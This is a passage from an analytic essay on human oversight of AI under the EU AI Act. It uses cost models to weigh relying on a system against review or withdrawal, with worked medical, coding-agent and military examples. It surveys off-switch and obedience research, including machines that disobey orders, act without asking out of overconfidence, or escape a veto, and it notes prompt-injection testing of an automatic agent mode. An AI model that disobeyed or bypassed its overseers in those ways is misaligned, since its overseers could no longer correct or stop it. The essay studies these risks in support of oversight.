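Article 14 does not require overseers to verify the reasoning behind each output. They can learn a system's capacities and limits from tests, and a good design can let them override or stop it. The difficulty is that they must oversee it "effectively", and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has settled when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

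In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat the rule as a duty to display a warning, although the law's demand for effective oversight implies that the warning should work. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but much of the bias depends on workload and training, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty.

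The duty would be hard to enforce. One bad approval does not prove bias, since a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Many cases also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold.

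Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts who examine the conditions of review, including records of how long each decision took. Such an expert could easily assess review at the benefits office. Planted errors would be better evidence because they directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. An office might not want those results, but if it planted errors routinely, it would have them before anyone sued.

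Better conditions would not be enough for some systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably during use. Once those requirements apply, the lawful choice would be to change such a system or not use it.

The GDPR's right to human intervention is easier to meet in one respect, because the caseworker doesn't have to follow the system's reasoning if they can put its answer aside, read the claimant's evidence and decide the claim afresh. This requires time, authority and the competence to decide unaided, so an office that lets its caseworkers lose that competence also loses its simplest way of complying. Where no person can match the system even with unlimited time, a fresh human decision may be worse for the person who asked for it. The reviewer can still correct wrong facts, raise circumstances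 the system did not consider, and stop the decision from taking effect while someone investigates.

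## How can one choose between relying, slowing down and withdrawing?

One way to choose is to estimate how much each option would lose on average and take the one that loses least. Suppose an AI system recommends changes to the live servers that a company's customers use. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a recommendation is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong recommendation takes effect
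- *c*, the catch rate of the people who review it
- *D*, the cost of the review, including the delay

If the company relies on the system, it loses *pL* per recommendation on average. If it slows down for review, it pays *D* every time, and the errors that reviewers miss still cost it *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Review therefore pays when

*D* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*cpL* > *D*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements.

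Suppose 1% of an AI's recommendations to a company are wrong, each wrong one costs $1,000,000, and a review costs $2,000. Relying on the AI without review then loses an average of $10,000 per recommendation. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, save $1,360 per recommendation, which is less than the review costs. Reviewers who catch 60% save $6,000, for a net gain of $4,000. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. If the company could halve the cost of review without lowering the catch rate, even reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors would save more than they cost.

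### Blocked decisions and people working alone

Reviewers also stop some good recommendations. If they block a share *f* of these, and each block costs *B*, review costs another (1 − *p*)*fB*. When *p* is 1%, *f* is 5% and *B* is $10,000, that adds $495.

The company could also take the decision back and have people make it alone. If they are wrong with probability *h* and their work costs *W*, the expected loss is *W* + *hL*. The table assumes that *h* is 3% and *W* is $5,000 per decision. It also includes the option of letting the system decide with an automated checker that costs almost nothing, catches 89% of errors and wrongly blocks 0.5% of good recommendations.

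| Option | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|
| Relying | $10,000 |
| Review that catches 13.6% | $11,135 |
| Review that catches 60% | $6,495 |
| People decide alone | $35,000 |
| Ceding, with the automated checker | About $1,150 |
| Making no change | Whatever the change would have been worth |

People working alone would have to be wrong less than about 0.15% of the time to do better than the 60% review. Ceding looks best here only because of the checker's assumed catch rate, and a checker that knows little about the company's servers could do much worse.

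### How long to spend checking

Reviewers can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that if a draft contains an error, a reviewer takes *t* minutes on average to find it, and is equally likely to find it in any minute of looking. The first minute of checking then has roughly a *p*/*t* chance of finding an error. Finding one saves *M* − *R* minutes, where *M* is the time lost if the error gets through and *R* is the time needed to repair it. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

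*p* > *t*/(*M* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, so checking saves time when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses about 34 minutes overall once the extra errors come to light. One who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven. It is therefore safer to assume a high error rate when the true rate is uncertain.

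Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked nine figures in short financial briefs. When he told them errors were ten times rarer than they really were, they checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers might not react so sharply.

### Where averages mislead

An average is a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt a company. If one wrong recommendation would lose $1,000,000 and bankrupt the company, relying on 100 recommendations that each have a 1% chance of being wrong creates a 63% chance of bankruptcy. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors lower that to 33%, which is still too high. The company should first reduce the possible loss or make the action reversible. If it can do neither, it should not use the system for changes that could bankrupt it.

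Some evaluators set limits that no other benefit can outweigh. In the proposed test for financial software, a system with a better overall score still fails if it too often confuses money paid out with money received. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses a law firm that could treat an untraceable citation as such a "red line". Similarly, the classifier in Anthropic's automatic mode is designed never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

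The error rate may be unknown too. At a 60% catch rate, the company's review is worthwhile if more than 0.33% of recommendations are wrong. By the rule of three, the company would need about 900 independent cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate was below that threshold. It also cannot treat the catch rate as fixed, since that rate may fall as errors become rarer. Measuring how many errors get through the whole arrangement is safer than multiplying separate estimates.

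Copies of one system can fail together. If 1,000 recommendations each have an independent 1% chance of error, the company can expect about ten errors and a loss of about $10 million. If instead there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes all 1,000 wrong, the average loss is the same, but the company loses either nothing or $1 billion. Reserves set aside for ten errors would fall far short of the $1 billion loss.

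Errors can also spread when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If *r* is the cost of reviewing an action, *k* the harm expected from an isolated unreviewed one, and *β* how strongly errors spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

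(*r* − *k*)/(2*βk*),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. When *k* is 30% of *r* and *β* is 1.5, the share is 78%. Without any spread, the cheapest choice would be to review nothing. The value of *β* is an assumption, but the model gives a reason to review some actions even when each one looks too cheap to check.

Averages also become unreliable when an adversary looks for the cases that reviewers miss. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against its newest models in automatic mode. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and the testers had tuned them to beat an older model. An attacker who could practise against the current system might do better.

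Finally, people can lose the ability to make decisions themselves if they hand over too many. Letting the system decide one claim at the benefits office might seem to do little harm, but letting it decide all of them would leave nobody able to take the work back. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adopts the term "passive loss of control" for what happens when people trust a system too much or have too many decisions to oversee. The office has to take this loss into account when it sets its overall policy.

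### When does a human veto help?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) makes the same comparison from the machine's side. It describes a robot that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always stops harmful actions and never stops good ones, waiting can only help, because it prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch.

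*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how much the value of asking a person first depends on that person being right. In its example, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks and Alice approves only bookings that benefit her, she says yes 60% of the time. Those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

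Now suppose Rob is more confident, and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − *ε*) × 45 − 0.1 × *ε* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*ε*.

| Rob's confidence that Alice wants the hotel | Booking at once | Asking, if Alice is never wrong | Asking stops helping if Alice is wrong more than |
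|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 18 | 31% of the time |
| 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% of the time |

A person who is often wrong can therefore improve the decisions of an uncertain machine but not those of a confident one. Asking the person can also carry a loss, and in the second row any loss above 0.5 cancels the benefit. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three assumptions behind the original result: human feedback carries no loss, the human is rational, and the human and machine play the game only once.

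Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a veto can do harm. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch. But Neth points out that the machine's choice whether to ask a human depends on its own confidence, which may be badly mistaken. An overconfident machine will act without asking when a veto would be most useful, perhaps before an irreversible change. The people responsible should therefore decide when the machine has to ask, using error rates they have measured themselves.

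### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) drops that assumption, and its main example is about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant writes code for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

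| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse when they are on version 1.0 and approve when they are on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result of running that code is −1. If the prompt showed the user which version the code was for, they could approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2.

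Given the last figure, it seems better to try improving a prompt before removing it. A developer who sees only a delete command lacks needed information, like a user who does not know which version the code is for. If the prompt also listed every program that had opened the folder in the past year, the developer could better judge whether to veto the deletion.

### Should a machine follow an order it thinks is wrong?

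*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and acts on that estimate. The second robot can do better on average unless the person always gives the best order. It must sometimes disobey to do so, so always giving people the last word means losing some accuracy.

The advantage can disappear when the robot's model of what the person cares about is incomplete. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the factors the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. An agent that doesn't know about a second project is missing a factor, which is the more dangerous fault, because it may take the developer's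 refusal for a mistake.

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey for a trial period while checking whether its model can explain the orders it receives. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should lean towards obedience for now. This fits Lijo's model, in which trusting a system too much is worse than trusting it too little.

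### An order for making the choice

These results suggest taking the steps in this order:

1. Make errors smaller or reversible where possible.
2. Rule out any option that carries an unacceptable chance of a loss nobody could recover from.
3. Measure the error rate, and use planted errors to measure the catch rate.
4. Compare the expected losses of the options that remain.
5. Repeat the comparison when the system, the workload or the stakes change.

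The three cases below use invented figures to show how this works.

### A coding agent's command

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's folder deletions is a mistake, and a recycle bin limits the cost of each mistake to an hour of the developer's work, worth $90. The expected loss per deletion is nine cents. Reading an approval prompt for ten seconds costs 25 cents of the developer's time, so asking would lose money even if the developer caught every mistake. The developer should let the agent delete these folders without asking, and audit a sample.

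If a command might erase a customer database, at a loss of $1,000,000, the same error rate gives an expected loss of $1,000. Half an hour of an engineer's time costs $45 and saves $600 if the engineer catches 60% of errors. If a classifier has already stopped 89% of the errors, the expected loss falls to $110. An engineer who catches 60% of the remaining errors then saves $66, which is still more than the review costs. One who catches only 5% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught what its classifier missed, saves about $5.50. A second check is therefore worth paying for only if the reviewer knows things the classifier does not.

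Few teams could put an exact figure on the harm each command might do, but they can sort commands by severity. Anthropic grades harm from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. A team could let the agent run the lowest-graded commands itself, hold the middle ones for an engineer to review, and withhold the access it would need to run the highest.

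### An urgent medical recommendation

Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Suppose a patient has had a stroke and the tool reports no bleeding. A drug that dissolves clots may help if the tool is right, but could kill the patient if it is wrong. Delay also harms the patient, because brain tissue is dying.

Suppose giving the drug to a patient with bleeding does 100 units of harm, withholding it from one who needs it does 20, and each minute of waiting does 0.1. If 2% of the scans that the tool calls clear show bleeding, and a radiologist who checks them catches 60% of those, the check prevents 1.2 units of harm per scan on average. If the radiologist also wrongly sees bleeding in 2% of the scans without it, those errors do about 0.4 units of harm per scan. The net benefit is then 0.8 units, which justifies a wait of up to about eight minutes.

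A hospital with a radiologist on duty should therefore wait for a quick review of the scan before giving the drug, which staff can prepare in the meantime. If the nearest radiologist is an hour away, waiting does more harm than it prevents, and the doctor should rely on the tool, provided the hospital has tested it on similar patients. If it has not, the doctor has to read the scan unaided.

The tool's two answers need different confidence thresholds. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that even with a perfect reviewer, the threshold depends on which error the system might be making. If a review counts as one unit of harm, this hospital should check a "clear" result when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a report of bleeding only when that chance exceeds 5%.

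### A military strike

Suppose an AI system recommends bombing a building. Nobody can sensibly put a number on how bad it would be to kill the people inside by mistake, but the operators only need to compare it roughly with the harm of a delay. If 1% of the recommended targets are wrong and an hour's review catches half of those, review is worthwhile as long as a wrong strike is at least 200 times as bad as an hour's delay, which is almost certainly true if the building will still be there in an hour.

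Every problem with averages also applies here. The deaths are irreversible, a strike may start a wider war, and commanders rarely know the system's error rate because strike sites may go uninvestigated. The enemy is also trying to deceive the system. One outdated database can produce many wrong targets at once, so a good average does not justify skipping the review. A commander should require confirmation that does not come through the same system, and the aircraft should not attack without it.

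When a missile is about to hit a ship, the crew has no time to review an automatic defence's decisions and would catch almost none of its errors. They have to leave the decision to fire to the system, after deciding which objects it may fire at and in which waters it may operate.

### Measured outcomes or reserved human authority

Some people would settle all such questions by measured results. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of software is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and as AI reviewers improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would catch. The argument about time is strong, but the number of remaining defects matters less than the harm they do, and a person may still catch a rare and expensive one that every AI reviewer misses. Each company can test this by planting such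 defects in its code and recording which reviewers find them.

Others hold that people should keep making certain decisions even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of benefit claims wrong and an AI system gets 2% wrong. If the office reserves the decisions for caseworkers, about 300 more claimants in every 10,000 receive a wrong decision. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain why it is worth the additional errors.

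Some of the explanations are about outcomes. Human decisions may be easier to contest, making them keeps people able to do the work, and caseworkers are less likely than copies of one system to make the same mistake everywhere at once. A fair measurement would include all of this, and the two sides could then largely agree on what to count. No experiment can settle the remaining disagreement, which is over whether citizens should be judged by someone who can answer to them, or a community should govern itself, whatever the error rates.

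The belief is most persuasive for questions with no agreed right answer, such as how severely to punish a crime or whether to go to war, because a machine cannot be more accurate about them. It is much less persuasive when the question is whether a scan shows bleeding, because the patient mainly needs the correct answer. It also does not justify a caseworker approving recommendations without reading them. Where a decision affects mainly one person, the office could tell that person the human and machine error rates and let them choose who decides.
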